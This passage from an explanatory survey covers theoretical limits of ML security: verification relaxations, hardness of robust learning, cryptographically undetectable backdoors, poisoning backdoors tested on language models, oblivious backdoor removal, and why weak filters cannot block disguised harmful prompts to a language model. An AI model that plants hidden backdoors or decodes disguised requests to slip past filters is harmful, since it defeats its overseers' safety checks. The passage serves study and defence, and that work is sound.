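To measure how much this matters, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds from this relaxation for networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10. The smallest adversarial changes that attacks could find were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest changes the relaxation could rule out, so many of those networks were probably safer than this kind of proof could show.

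Other verifiers have since got past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation for single neurons that let verifiers prove substantially more. Today's leading verifiers combine relaxations with splitting the problem into cases. These methods gain precision by doing more computation.

### Tasks that are too hard to learn robustly

A developer who could verify any network would still have to find a robust one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed tasks in which a modest amount of data contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding the classifier would take an infeasible amount of computation. Learning an accurate classifier that need not be robust is much easier in these tasks.

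The proof covers learners that use the data only through statistical queries, which return the average of any chosen function over the data, with limited precision. These learners cannot inspect individual examples. Many common methods fit this description, including gradient descent when each step averages over many examples. The result shows that computation can be the obstacle to robust learning, but does not establish that this is the case for photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has kept rising with better methods and more generated data, so a barrier at the level reached in 2018 seems unlikely.

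Computational hardness can also work in the defender's favour. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task and a classifier for which small adversarial changes exist, but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find them than one with unlimited power. This resembles the guarantee for digital signatures, where forgeries exist but nobody can feasibly find them. Nobody has turned this construction into a defence for ordinary images.

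### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptography can help an attacker in much the same way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a client and secretly adds a backdoor. The backdoored model contains the public key of a signature scheme. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the same model without the backdoor.

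The attacker has the private key and can make as many triggers as he likes. A client who only submits inputs and looks at the answers will never notice a difference, because finding an input on which the two models differ is as hard as forging a signature.

A client who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in models trained by certain methods, even from someone who has the weights and the training data. These methods compute many randomly chosen functions of the input and learn only how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data but draws the random functions from a rigged distribution. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can distinguish the rigged distribution from the correct one.

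This stronger result covers specific methods that use random features, not deep learning in general. The attacker must also control the random numbers, so a client who supplies them and demands a proof of training would block this attack. An undetectable backdoor also doesn't invalidate a certificate. If a verifier proves that no change to an input within some limit alters a model's answer, no trigger within that limit can work on that input, whoever trained the model.

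An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises triggers. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

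Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance level when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, so it doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training, or optimise the poisoned inputs using the secret rule.

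### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Sometimes a client can make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on random self-reducibility, meaning that the correct answer for any input can be computed from the correct answers for random inputs.

Suppose the inputs are lists of whole numbers modulo a prime, and the correct answer $h(x)$ is a weighted sum of the entries, with unknown weights. Then for any list $r$,

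$$h(x) = h(x + r) - h(r).$$

To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, the client draws $r$ at random and queries the model on $x + r$ and $r$, but never on $x$ itself. Each query on its own is a completely random list, so an attacker who chose $x$ as a trigger has no influence over either. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this 15 times and taking the most common result cuts the chance of error to below one in a billion.

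This works without access to the model's weights or code, but it depends on the structure of the correct answers. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign gives a meaningless image, and nobody knows a formula that recovers "stop" from the labels of such images. The lack of a specification for tasks like this limits certificates and also backdoor removal.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

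Companies often block harmful prompts by putting a small filter that uses little computation in front of a large language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering a model's prompts or outputs can be computationally infeasible. The results concern filters that treat the model as a black box. They are based on limits on computing power, unlike Vassilev's argument, which is based on Gödel's theorem.

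A harmful request could be disguised so that the model can decode it but the filter cannot. If the filter has no feasible way to compute the difference between this prompt and a harmless one, it must block both or let both through. Checking the output has the same weakness if the model also disguises its answer.

Such a theorem shows that some combinations of model and filter cannot be secured, not that attackers can defeat every filter in use. The disguise works only if the model can decode the request and complies with it. A company could train the model to refuse such requests after decoding them, or use a filter as powerful as the model, which would cost much more. It could also block all text that the filter cannot interpret, but this would reject some legitimate prompts and fail if the attacker could hide the request in ordinary-looking text.
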